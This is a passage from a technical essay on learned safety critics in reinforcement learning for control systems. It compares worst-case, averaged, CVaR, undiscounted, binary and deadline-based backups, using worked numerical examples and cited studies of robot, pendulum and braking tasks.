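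The table compares the two rules, with the averaging rule both undiscounted and in Fisac and colleagues' discounted backup.

| Future | Highest next value, γ = 1 | Average next value, γ = 1 | Average next value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain failure at step 20 | +1 | +1 | +0.64 |
| B: 5% chance of failure at step 1 | +1 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| C: 0.1% chance at every step | +1 | +1 | −0.82 |
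| D: near miss at step 20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.22 |

In the last column, D scores higher than C, although D never fails and C eventually does, so any threshold on that critic that rejects C also rejects D.

### An adversary who picks the disturbance

Taking the highest next value amounts to assuming that an adversary decides what happens. The backup becomes

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of max over d of V(s′)},

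where d is the disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft's manoeuvre. The formula contains no probabilities, so B would still score +1 if its chance of failure were one in a billion.

The worst case also depends on who moves first. Suppose a car and a pedestrian can each go left or right and collide if they choose the same side. The car can always avoid a collision if it chooses after seeing the pedestrian's move, but if the pedestrian chooses second, as the adversary does in the formula, the worst case is a collision whichever side the car picks.

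This approach needs a limit on what the adversary may do. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with a wall one metre away on each side. At each step, a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one centimetre shifts it sideways. This error can be any size, so an adversary that can pick any possible shift can put the robot into a wall on the next step. Every action therefore gets a positive score, and a threshold of zero rejects them all.

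The engineer can limit the adversary to shifts of three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of steps. But over 1,000 steps there is a 93% chance that at least one shift exceeds the limit, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. A limit of five standard deviations reduces this chance to about 0.06%, but it lets the adversary push the robot five centimetres in the same direction at every step. If the robot can correct only four centimetres per step, this adversary eventually pushes it into the wall, so the critic rejects every action, even though real random shifts would mostly cancel out.

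Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) note in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* that worst-case analysis assumes bounded disturbances and can produce controllers that are too cautious in practice. They add that when noise is unbounded, engineers usually define safety as a probability. Ganai and colleagues also consider worst-case solutions potentially too conservative and describe the use of probabilistic models as ongoing research. Of the seven methods in their overview table that learn without a model of the system, five assume no noise.

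Modelling the disturbance as an adversary still makes sense when the disturbance has a firm physical limit, or when it comes from an opponent or another driver whose behaviour nobody can describe with reliable probabilities.

### Converting an averaged margin into a failure probability

With averaging, Fisac and colleagues' backup for a fixed continuation policy is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), E[V(s′)]}.

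Suppose every safe state has a margin of −a and every failure state a margin of +b, where a and b are positive. A failure state then scores b whatever follows, because no later margin can be higher. In a safe state, the average next value can't be below −a, so the maximum always equals E[V(s′)], and the backup simplifies to

V(s) = −(1 − γ)a + γ E[V(s′)].

Now write each value as V = −a + (a + b)p. Substituting this on both sides gives

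p(s) = γ E[p(s′)] in safe states and p(s) = 1 in failure states.

This is the backup of a discounted failure-probability critic, so p is the discounted failure probability E[γᵀ]. The averaged margin critic has learned the same quantity on a different scale:

V = −a + (a + b) E[γᵀ].

A threshold of zero therefore accepts an action if its discounted failure probability is at most

a/(a + b).

With margins of −1 and +1, this limit is one half. An engineer who chose a threshold of zero because it marks the exact boundary of the safe set in a deterministic system would accept a 50% chance of failure on the next step, or slightly more at γ = 0.99.

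An engineer can use the same formula to choose the limit. With a = 1 and a threshold of zero, a failure margin of b = 19 sets the limit at a discounted probability of 5%, and b = 99 sets it at 1%. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the margins at ±1 and move the threshold to −0.9 for a 5% limit.

When a critic averages over outcomes, the size of the margins determines how much risk it accepts. With the undiscounted deterministic backup, the safe set depends only on the signs of the margins. If one engineer records every crash as +1 and another records every crash as +19, their averaging critics accept different actions at a threshold of zero.

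An average margin converts exactly to a failure probability only when all safe states share one margin and all failures share another. When margins vary, the average also reflects how far the system stays from failure and how badly it fails. This can be useful, because a 5% chance of overrunning a line by a centimetre should worry an operator less than a 5% chance of overrunning it by thirty metres, yet the failure probability is the same in both cases. But averaging also lets large margins in most runs offset a serious failure in a few.

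### The order of the average and the maximum

Once margins vary, it also matters whether the critic averages before or after taking the maximum. For a fixed continuation policy and no discount, there are three candidates:

- The backup max{h(s), E[V(s′)]} averages first. Its value is the highest average margin that an inspector could record by stopping the system once, at a moment chosen without knowledge of the future.
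- The backup E[max{h(s), V(s′)}] takes the maximum separately for each possible next state and then averages.
- The expected worst margin, E[max over t of h(sₜ)], finds the worst moment of each complete run and then averages over runs.

Two small systems show the difference. In one, the margin starts at 0 and then moves to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other, it passes through −1 before moving to +1 or −1. In both, the margin then stays constant.

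| Path of the margin | max{h, E[V′]} | E[max{h, V′}] | E[max h] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then ±1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, then −1, then ±1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In both systems, the worst margin is +1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, because a run that ends at −1 has already been at 0. The expected worst margin is therefore 0.5. Averaging before taking the maximum gives 0 instead, because +1 and −1 average to 0. Taking the maximum for each next state and then averaging gives the correct 0.5 on the shorter path. On the longer path it gives 0, because the middle state's value is already the average of +1 and −1, and the maximum of that average and the starting margin is 0.

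The candidates always rank in this order because, by Jensen's inequality, the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima. Both backups can therefore underestimate the expected worst margin but never overestimate it. They agree for B and C, because a constant safe margin never exceeds the value that follows it. For the same reason, a failure-probability critic, with its 0/1 signal, avoids this underestimation.

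The value a critic learns depends on how its training targets are computed. *λ-Reachability* (2026) applies the discounted backup to sampled steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Its equations describe a deterministic system, so every sample from a given state has the same target. In a random system, the targets vary and the estimate settles at their average. If each target is the maximum of h(s) and the value of one sampled next state, the critic therefore learns E[max{h, V′}], even if the written backup has the average inside the maximum. To learn the written version, an engineer can train the network to predict E[V(s′)] alone and take the maximum with h(s) afterwards.

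Confusing the average of a maximum with the maximum of an average has also caused errors in work on rewards. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) studies agents that maximize the largest reward in an episode instead of the total, and reports that the first such method, from 2006, wrongly exchanged the average and the maximum. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a corrected learning rule, E[max{r, γQ′}], but when outcomes are random this rule still gives only a lower bound on the expected maximum. In a grid-world test, an agent using the corrected rule accepted a penalty of 8 to reach the largest single reward, 9, while an ordinary agent preferred the path with the highest total.

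Veviurko and colleagues show that this can reverse a decision. If we read their rewards as danger scores, both policies in their example first meet a danger of 6. The first policy then meets 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the second meets 9 or 7. The expected worst danger is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. The nested backup instead gives 6 and 8, so a safety filter would choose the first policy even though its expected worst danger is higher. Veviurko and colleagues say the methods of Fisac and colleagues (2019) and Hsu and colleagues (2021) have the same limitation and apply only to deterministic environments and policies.

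Their remedy is to tell the critic the highest value so far. With a running maximum y as an extra input, the undiscounted danger version predicts

V(s, y) = E[max{y, h(s₀), h(s₁), …}].

In the longer of the two small systems, the critic in the middle state now receives y = 0 as an input. The maximum is max{0, +1} = 1 in half of the runs and max{0, −1} = 0 in the others, which averages to the correct 0.5. With a discount, the running maximum has to be divided by γ at each step, like the remaining budget in Brahmanage and Kumar's method. Veviurko and colleagues prove that the resulting backup is a contraction and that its fixed point is the correct value function.

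Their theory assumes rewards of zero or more, so an engineer would have to add a constant to negative margins. With a discount, that constant affects the look-ahead, as it does in Akametalu and colleagues' method. The running maximum also changes the best behaviour, because an agent that has already come within 0.05 of failure gains nothing under this objective by keeping a larger distance for the rest of the run.

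### A critic with both an adversary and an average

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine an adversary with averaging. In the danger convention, their safety backup for a given pair of policies is

Q(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), E[Q(s′, a′, d′)]}.

The adversary sees the agent's action a before choosing the disturbance d. The average is over any randomness that remains after both have chosen. In the next state, the agent chooses a′ and the adversary then chooses d′.

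B's score therefore depends on the source of its 5% risk. If the adversary can decide whether the failure happens, B scores +0.98 at γ = 0.99. If the risk stays at 5% whatever the adversary does, B scores −0.90 and passes a threshold of zero.

The operator is "unified" because it caps a second value function, the joint value, which predicts reward, at the safety value. In the paper's sign convention, higher means safer, so the agent can't raise an action's joint value above its safety value by collecting more reward. The safety backup is a contraction for a fixed policy, and the capped backup is a contraction for a fixed safety critic. But the policy changes during training and the safety critic has to follow it, so Rao and colleagues let the safety critic learn on a faster timescale than the joint value.

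For finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, they prove that learning converges to policies that earn the highest possible reward without leaving the safe set. Under the theorem's conditions, these policies stay in the safe set with probability 1 against every permitted sequence of disturbances. This guarantee is much stronger than the 50% limit derived above for an averaged critic, and the difference comes from an assumption.

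Rao and colleagues assume that whenever an action has any chance of leaving the safe set, some disturbance gives it a clearly dangerous score. Averaging alone doesn't ensure this. If the adversary can't affect B's 5% risk, B can leave the safe set but scores −0.90, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. With margins of ±1, the assumption requires that the adversary be able to raise the discounted failure probability above one half for every action that could leave the safe set. Rao and colleagues say they can't derive the assumption from their theory because it depends on scores outside the safe set, about which the theory assumes nothing.

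The safety proof also requires that learning start close to value functions that already rank safe actions above unsafe ones, and that the sampled targets equal the written backup on average. Targets based on a single next state don't generally meet the second condition, because their average is E[max{h, V′}], while the backup is max{h, E[V′]}. The first is never below the second, so the error is at least on the cautious side.

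The cap also lowers the value of perfectly safe behaviour when safety values are small compared with rewards. Rao and colleagues multiply the margins by a large constant K to prevent this. This doesn't correct B's score, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the score's sign.

In an exact calculation for a double integrator, K = 20,000 matched the best safe policy, while K = 10,000 fell short of it by 0.54 on average. A simpler method, which blocked unsafe actions and otherwise followed a separately computed reward value, fell short by 0.30. None of these methods violated the constraint, but the system was deterministic, so the test did not cover averaging over random outcomes.

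A method called JointSAC was used to train neural networks on eleven larger tasks, all simulated control problems. In the walking and balancing tasks, an adversary pushed the robot while it tried to move or stay upright. Other tasks imposed speed limits. Each task had five training runs, each followed by 300 test episodes.

The average cost was zero to two decimal places on seven tasks and between 0.01 and 0.03 on the other four. The highest value, 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.08, was for Hopper, a one-legged robot. If each fall adds 1 to the cost, that is about three falls per hundred episodes. The large spread suggests most violations came from one of the five training runs.

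A separate safety filter also had zero average cost on seven tasks, including Hopper, but its average cost reached 0.35 on another. On Hopper, JointSAC earned almost three times as much reward as the filter. JointSAC was therefore both safe and effective in these tests, though it had some violations. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. The experiments also barely test the choice between averaging over outcomes and taking the worst one, because the MuJoCo simulator calculates the next state deterministically from the action and the push.

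### Averaging only the worst cases

An operator may find the worst case too cautious and the average too lenient. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that lies between them. CVaR at level α is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 100%, it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

For B's worst margin, CVaR is −0.9 at α = 100%, −0.5 at 20%, 0 at 10% and +1 at 5% or less. At 10%, for example, the worst tenth of runs consists half of failures and half of safe runs, which average to zero. For margins of −a and +b and an undiscounted failure probability p, a threshold of zero on CVaR means

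p ≤ αa/(a + b).

With margins of ±1, choosing α = 10% therefore limits the failure probability to 5%.

When failures differ in severity, CVaR provides information that a failure probability leaves out. Chapman and colleagues use stormwater as an example. Engineers care about the highest water level because it indicates the extent of a flood and the flow through the outlets. Building pipes for the worst conceivable flow may cost too much, and the probability of an overflow doesn't measure its size. With CVaR, engineers can plan for the average peak level over, say, the worst 5% of storms.

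CVaR is harder to back up than an average. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that their CVaR problem doesn't satisfy Bellman's principle, so they solve a related problem that yields a smaller, conservative safe set. The 2021 paper by Chapman and colleagues solves the original problem by adding the running maximum to the state. It relies on writing CVaR as

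CVaR = min over z of { z + E[max(Y − z, 0)]/α },

where Y is the worst margin of a run. For each value of z, the algorithm finds the policy that minimizes the average on the right, then chooses the best z. The extra state variable and the repeated calculations limit this method to small systems. Their numerical example has two state variables and uses dynamic programming rather than a learned critic.

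*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) avoids the extra variable by calculating an upper bound. It replaces the maximum with a sum of exponentials, in which the largest term dominates. One bound of this kind is

CVaR ≤ (1/β) ln( E[Σ exp(βh(sₜ))]/α ),

where β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The expression inside the logarithm is an expected total cost, so an ordinary undiscounted cost critic could learn it. For B over twenty steps, with α = 5% and a failure that lasts one step, the true CVaR is 1. The bound is 1.004 at β = 5 but 5.06 at β = 1, so a poor choice of β makes the critic far too cautious.

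A learned critic can also predict the whole distribution of outcomes instead of one number. A common design has many outputs, each of which estimates a different quantile of the future cost. Averaging the highest estimates gives CVaR, which distinguishes a guaranteed one-step violation from a 10% chance of a ten-step violation. Both have the same expected cost, but at α = 10% the first has a CVaR of 1 and the second has a CVaR of 10.

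The same design can predict the distribution of the worst margin. For a fixed continuation policy, the critic takes the maximum of h(s) and each possible future outcome, and averages only at the end. It doesn't need a running maximum as an extra input. In the longer of the two small systems, the middle state has outcomes of +1 and −1. At the starting state, where h is 0, taking the maximum changes these to +1 and 0, which average to the correct value of 0.5.

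Tail estimates need more data than averages do. At α = 1%, only ten of every thousand recorded runs belong to the tail. If no recorded run contains a failure, the critic's training data include no direct evidence of how bad a failure would be.

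## Learning a critic without a discount

A discounted critic gives late failures too little weight. An engineer could avoid this by training with γ = 1, which turns the failure-probability backup into

V(s) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) E[V(s′)],

where i(s) is again the failure indicator. The chance of ever failing is a solution of this equation, but often not the only one.

The equation for a safe state that loops to itself forever is V = V, which every number satisfies. A wrong value there also distorts the values of the states before it. In future B, the system fails on the next step with probability 5% and otherwise enters such a loop. If the loop has the value v, the action's score is 0.05 + 0.95v. This is the correct 0.05 if v = 0, but 0.525 if v = 0.5 and 1 if v = 1, and all three solutions satisfy the equation in every state.

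A positive value in a safe loop makes a failure critic overstate the danger, which errs on the side of caution, but the same error is dangerous in a critic that predicts success. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an agent chooses between a state that fulfils its task, with a value of 1, and a dead end that loops to itself. The dead end's value can be any constant, and if it is 2, the agent chooses the dead end. Xuan and colleagues cite several methods that allow γ = 1 in such loops and warn that learning may then fail to converge or may settle on a wrong solution.

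Reach-avoid margins have the same problem. Suppose a state outside the goal always leads back to itself, and has a goal margin of +1 and a safety margin of −1. The undiscounted backup gives V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. A negative solution would mean that the agent can reach the goal safely, although it never gets there. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) points out that such solutions can give the wrong reach-avoid set, and proposes a discounted value function.

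### The smallest solution is the right one

The true failure probability is the smallest solution with no negative values. To see why, we can start with a table of zeros, V₀, and apply the backup n + 1 times. Each entry is then the probability of failing within n steps. As n grows, the entries rise towards the probability of ever failing.

Now let W be any other nonnegative solution. It is at least as large as V₀ everywhere. The backup preserves this order, because raising the next values never lowers the result. Applying the backup to both tables leaves W unchanged and turns V₀ into V₁, so W is at least as large as V₁. The same argument applies to V₂ and every later table, so W is at least as large as the limit everywhere.

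A table that starts from zero therefore approaches the right answer, but knowing when to stop is hard. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the usual rule, stopping when two successive rounds are close, can give arbitrarily wrong results. In future C, the safe state's value after successive backups is 0, 0.001 and 0.001999. A program that stops once no value changes by more than 0.0009999 would stop at 0.001999 and report about a 0.2% chance of failure instead of 100%.

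The argument also requires exact backups and initial estimates at or below the true values, which a neural network may not provide. An untrained network with a sigmoid output typically starts near 0.5. Even if the engineer first trains it to output zero, an update that raises the score of a dangerous state can also raise the scores of similar safe states. Suppose this raises the score of a safe state that loops back to itself to 0.1. Without a discount, the state's next training target is its own score, 0.1, so training preserves the error. With γ = 0.99, the targets would be 0.099, then 0.098, and the error would gradually fade.

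### When there is only one solution

Tkachev and Abate (2012) show in *Regularization of Bellman equations for infinite-horizon probabilistic properties* that the equation has a unique solution if and only if the safe region contains no absorbing subset. A set of states is absorbing if the process, once inside, stays there with probability 1. They consider a random process without a choice of actions, and assume that the safe region is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary space) and that the transition probabilities have a density that is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how abruptly it can change.

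If there is none, then after some number of steps m, the chance of still being in the safe region is below 1 from every starting state. If α is the largest of these chances, every m + 1 backups multiply the error by at most α. The chance of leaving the safe region therefore shrinks the error as a discount factor would.

In the running example, the solution is unique for A, which is certain to have failed after 20 steps, and for C, whose 0.1% chance of leaving the safe state acts like a discount factor of 0.999. It is not unique for B or D, which can stay safe forever. If failure is the only way out of the safe region, a unique solution therefore means that the system is certain to fail from every state there, so a critic is unnecessary. The condition is more useful for tasks in which every run eventually reaches a goal or a failure. The unfinished states then contain no absorbing subset,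 and the unique solution can be any probability between 0 and 1.

When there is an absorbing subset, Tkachev and Abate insert its known value, here a failure probability of 0, and solve the equation only for the remaining states. Xuan and colleagues similarly prove that setting the value of every dead-end loop to zero makes the solution unique again in their problem.

To find the largest absorbing subset, Tkachev and Abate start with the whole safe region and repeatedly remove the states from which the process might leave what remains. In their example, the process moves among four locations, each with a continuous variable between 0 and 1. The fourth location is unsafe, and the process can never leave the first. Two rounds of removal leave only the first location. The process stays safe forever if it starts in the first location, faces a risk that depends on the continuous variable if it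 starts in the second, and is certain to fail if it starts in the third. They acknowledge that the search is difficult in general. If an engineer knows only an inner and an outer approximation of the subset, the error in the probabilities is at most proportional to the size of the gap between the two approximations.

### Closing in from below and above

Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities from a known model and addresses the stopping problem with interval iteration, which keeps two tables. The lower table starts at 0 everywhere except in failure states, and the upper table starts at 1 everywhere except in states known to be safe forever. The program applies the same backup to both, and the true probability always lies between them. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a version that stops when the relative difference between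 the tables at the starting state falls below a threshold, often 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶.

In C, the upper value is 1 from the start and the lower value climbs towards it, with the gap falling below 0.01 after about 4,600 backups. A safety filter can sometimes decide sooner, because it can accept an action once the upper value is at or below the threshold and reject it once the lower value is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it can reject C after about 107 backups.

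Loops are still a problem, because a safe loop that starts at 1 in the upper table stays there. When an agent can choose its actions, the same happens in any end component, a group of states in which some policy can remain forever. Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between two safe rooms or leave through an exit with a 10% risk of failure. The highest failure probability under any policy is 10%, but each room's upper value is set to the other's, so both stay at 1. As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains, the program first replaces the whole group with a single state that has only the actions leading out. The upper value then falls to 10%. The lowest failure probability is 0, because the agent can stay in the rooms forever, and the program can enter this value in advance.

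Kohlen and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify interval iteration, including how it rounds numbers. This was worth checking because an earlier implementation of a related version diverged on some inputs. But interval iteration needs the transition probabilities and a complete list of states, and an agent that learns from experience usually has neither.

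### A critic with only two values

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, train a network without a discount and without knowing the whole absorbing subset. They consider deterministic systems with a finite number of actions. Their critic b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after the action and 0 if some later behaviour avoids it forever. The backup is

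b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min over a′ of b(s′, a′).

An action is therefore unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. Because all values are 0 or 1, the sum is also a maximum, as in the failure-probability backup.

This backup also has many solutions, including one that scores every action 1. Castellano and colleagues prove that under every other solution, the agent can avoid failure forever from any state with at least one action that scores 0. The region formed by these states contains no failure states, because every action in a failure state scores 1. As with worst-case scores of zero or less, each action that scores 0 leads to a state that also has such an action, so the agent can stay in the region forever.

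They also prove that the system can't enter the region from outside. If a state that is not a failure had an action leading into the region, the backup would give that action a score of 0, and the state would already belong to the region. A wrong solution can still leave out safe states. For example, if there are two sealed rooms and both are safe, a solution may mark only one of them. But it never includes a state from which failure is unavoidable, so the error may restrict the agent more than necessary but doesn't make it less safe.

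The network can still collapse into a solution that labels every state-action pair unsafe. To avoid this, the algorithm starts with pairs that the engineer knows are safe, such as those near the system's resting point or from a controller with a good safety record, and always labels them 0. Castellano and colleagues found that including these pairs helped prevent the collapse.

Training alternates between collecting data and correcting labels:

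1. The agent runs episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network considers safe.
2. The program uses the backup to compute a label for each recorded step and adds those with a label of at least ½ to a set of unsafe examples.
3. The network trains on the safe and unsafe examples until it classifies all of them correctly.
4. The program recomputes the unsafe labels with the updated network. If any example is now wrong, training continues.

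Training uses a classification loss (binary cross-entropy) instead of a regression loss. If the critic outputs 0.8 for the best action in the next state, the step counts as unsafe, so the 0.2 gap between that output and 1 doesn't carry back to earlier states the way it would in a critic that learns probabilities. The boundary between safe and unsafe is always 0.5, so the engineer has no threshold to tune.

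The theorem covers solutions that satisfy the backup for every state and action, but the program can check only recorded steps. Its check also skips recorded steps whose computed label is safe, even if the network classifies them as unsafe. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned a solution.

### The pendulum test

Castellano and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which fails when it falls past the horizontal. The agent could apply five levels of torque. Each episode started in a state from which failure was avoidable and ended at a failure or after 200 steps. The known safe data were a small grid of states and actions near the upright position.

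They compared their critic with Fisac and colleagues' discounted margin critic at γ = 0.9999, using five training runs. Their method had significantly fewer failures during training. Differences in how the agents explored may explain part of this. The baseline's exploration rate fell only from 0.95 to 0.57, and if its exploratory actions ignored the critic, they would have caused many of its failures.

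After training, the agents chose at random among the actions their critic accepted. The binary critic's safety rate was perfect according to the paper's text, but "almost perfect" according to a figure caption. The margin critic reached 100% only with strict thresholds, which left the agent less freedom to explore. Castellano and colleagues measured this freedom by the policy's entropy, which is higher when the agent chooses more evenly among more actions.

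The result supports the binary method as a whole, but it is weak evidence against discounting. At γ = 0.9999, an event 200 steps away keeps 98% of its weight, so the discount probably had little effect. The methods also differ in their danger signal, their loss and their use of known safe data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The pendulum is a single small task, and the theory doesn't cover random transitions. A critic with only two values can't give B a score of 0.05. If it counted any positive chance of failure as unsafe, it would reject both B and C. The method also needs a finite list of actions, but many robots choose from a continuous range.

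### Counting the steps that remain

Another way to train at γ = 1 is to give the critic a deadline. With k steps left, the backup is

Qₖ(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) E[Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′)], with Q₀(s, a) = i(s).

Each value depends only on values with fewer steps left, so the equation can't reduce to V = V, even for a looping state. The unique solution is the probability of failing within k steps.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) uses this calculation to choose actions that minimize the chance of reaching the unsafe set in the time remaining. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (2024) adds the remaining time to the state and defines a reward that totals 1 if a run stays safe until the deadline and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of staying safe, so ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate it. *Statistically Model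 Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns separate lower and upper bounds from samples for each number of remaining steps, and limits the probability that its final verdict is wrong.

A threshold of 0.1 now means at most a 10% chance of failure within k steps. With k = 50, a certain failure at step 50 scores 1, while one at step 51 scores 0. If the software counts down to the end of an episode, an action taken with three steps left can pass even though it makes a crash in four steps unavoidable. This is reasonable if the robot will be switched off then. If it will keep running, the software should use the full 50-step score at every step.

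Errors still accumulate with a deadline, but only up to a limit. If the network's scores differ from their backed-up values by up to 0.01 at each level, the scores can be wrong by up to 0.5 after 50 levels. A discounted critic with γ = 0.98 has the same limit.

The method also works for margins. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, divide the time before a deadline into slices and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. In the danger convention, the backup for one slice is

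V(s) = max{h(s), (1 − β) V_later(s) + β min over a of V(s′)}.

V_later is the finished network for the next slice, s′ is the state after a short movement, and β is a number below 1 that depends on the time step sizes. V_later stays fixed during training, so errors can feed back into the same slice only through the part multiplied by β. This makes the backup a contraction even without a discount. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact calculation approaches the undiscounted worst margin as the time steps shrink.

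A score of zero or less then means some behaviour keeps the system safe until the deadline. The method needs a model of how the system moves, and errors in a finished network still carry over to earlier time slices. To avoid accepting unsafe states, Lee and colleagues also simulate the learned policy and train on whichever estimate indicates more danger. They report competitive results on systems with up to 40 state variables.

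### Raising the discount factor during training

An engineer can also start with a low γ and raise it towards 1. For a failure-probability critic, this leads to the correct solution among the many that exist at γ = 1. The discounted score of a safe loop is 0 for every γ below 1, so its limit is also 0, and all other scores rise towards the true failure probability. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) similarly proves that its discounted safety value approaches the undiscounted value for every fixed policy.

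The engineer still has to stop raising γ before it reaches 1, or errors in safe loops will no longer fade. They fade more slowly as γ approaches 1. An error takes 69 backups to halve at γ = 0.99 and 6,931 at γ = 0.9999.

Raising γ during training changes what the threshold means. With a threshold of 0.1, the look-ahead for a failure that is certain to happen grows from 21 steps at γ = 0.9 to 2,301 at γ = 0.999. A filter that is active throughout training therefore becomes stricter even though the threshold stays the same. After training, the final γ determines what the threshold permits. The table compares deadlines and final discount factors for the running example.

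| Future | Within 50 steps | Within 1,000 steps | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain failure at step 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1 |
| B: 5% chance of failure at step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: 0.1% chance at every step | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| D: near miss at step 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.1 accepts C with a 50-step deadline or a final γ of 0.99 and rejects it in the other columns.

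Raising γ may not help if the critic learns too slowly for information about failures to reach its estimates for earlier states. *λ-Reachability* tested Fisac and colleagues' margin critic on a simulated humanoid robot, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. In a balance task on flat ground, the critic wrongly scored 49% of the states that led to a failure as safe. The error rate was 0.2% with the paper's own method, which uses the recorded margins over a random number of steps, 100 on average, before it uses the critic's estimate.

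A parameter δ makes this method a contraction. The target uses the critic's estimate after n steps with probability δⁿ, and otherwise it is the worst recorded margin. If the method looks only one step ahead, its average target is the same as in Fisac and colleagues' backup, with δ in place of γ. The paper's one-step version had an error rate of 47%. If it used the default δ of 0.99, as seems likely, it was in effect a critic with a constant discount factor of 0.99, and gradually raising γ did not improve on it.

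On a physical robot, the multi-step method's error rate rose to 20% for balance and 31% for avoiding thrown balls, compared with 45% and 72% for the critic with the rising γ. A threshold of zero on either critic would therefore accept many states that lead to failure.

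## Whose future behaviour the critic assumes, and what repeated checks add up to

An action's danger depends partly on what the agent does next, so a critic scores the action together with a continuation policy. Two critics with the same target and discount factor can disagree completely if they assume different continuation policies.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at its top speed of 20 metres per second. It makes ten decisions per second, so it covers 2 metres per step. Its brakes can stop it within 40 metres. The table gives the undiscounted failure probability of holding speed for one more step.

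| What the car does after that step | Score at 100 m | Score at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a task policy that never brakes | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the task policy until a filter brakes at 50 m | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the task policy until a filter brakes at 30 m | 1 | 1 |
| Brakes as hard as possible | 0 | 1 |

At 40 metres the scores agree, because one more step leaves 38 metres, which is too little for any behaviour to prevent the crash. At 100 metres, the same action can be harmless or lead to a crash, depending on the behaviour that follows.

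A critic of the current task policy predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Used as a filter, it can be needlessly strict. Without a discount, it would stop this car from driving towards the wall however far away the wall was. Its scores also change as the task policy learns. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares a policy after 50 training steps with the same policy after 10,000 in a simulated emergency-braking task. The region from which the policy stayed safe was small at first and grew towards the largest region that any policy could achieve.

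A critic of the filtered policy predicts what the protected agent will actually do, but the filter and the critic's scores depend on each other. Srinivasan and colleagues define SQRL's critic for a policy restricted to safe actions, although their code samples future actions from the unrestricted policy. Recovery RL's critic evaluates the combination of its task and recovery policies. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, argue that this can cause unnecessary interventions, because the score includes risks that the task policy will take later.

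A critic that assumes the best available avoidance behaviour predicts only whether the action leaves a way to avoid failure. This suits a filter if the software actually uses that avoidance behaviour when needed. If the software rejects an action and then draws another from a policy that never brakes, the score of 0 at 100 metres is wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore train a separate backup policy to minimise the probability of failure, and this policy is both the one their critic evaluates and the one that takes control after a rejection. An imperfect backup can only raise the score above the best-avoidance value, so the error is on the cautious side if the critic evaluates the backup correctly.

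### Repeating a check that allows no risk

Let Q* be a failure-probability critic that assumes best avoidance, and let V*(s) be the lowest score of any action in state s. With a threshold of zero, every allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action, as it does for a worst-case critic. This holds even when outcomes are random. If Q*(s, a) = 0 in a safe state, the average of V*(s′) must be 0, and because scores can't be negative, every possible next state has an action that scores 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classical result. A shield is a filter that replaces an agent's unsafe choices. With a threshold of zero, it prevents every failure and never interferes with a policy that is already perfectly safe.

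The drawback of the zero-risk shield is that it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of failure. In a test that involved crossing a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, it allowed only 2% of a reward-seeking agent's choices.

The argument also requires a critic that looks far enough ahead. Yang and colleagues simulated a braking controller that checked only the next five steps for violations. It kept finding plans that passed this check until a collision was unavoidable. By the fourth step it was braking as hard as it could, but it could no longer stop in time.

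### Repeating a check that allows some risk

Now suppose a robot can choose between a safe path and a shortcut along a ledge at every step. The shortcut has a 1% chance of a fall and otherwise leads back to the same choice. Under best avoidance, the shortcut scores 0.01, because the critic assumes that the robot will take the safe path from then on. With a threshold of 0.01, the filter accepts the shortcut every time. After 100 steps, the robot has fallen with probability

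1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Every individual score is correct, but the robot never becomes as careful as the critic assumes.

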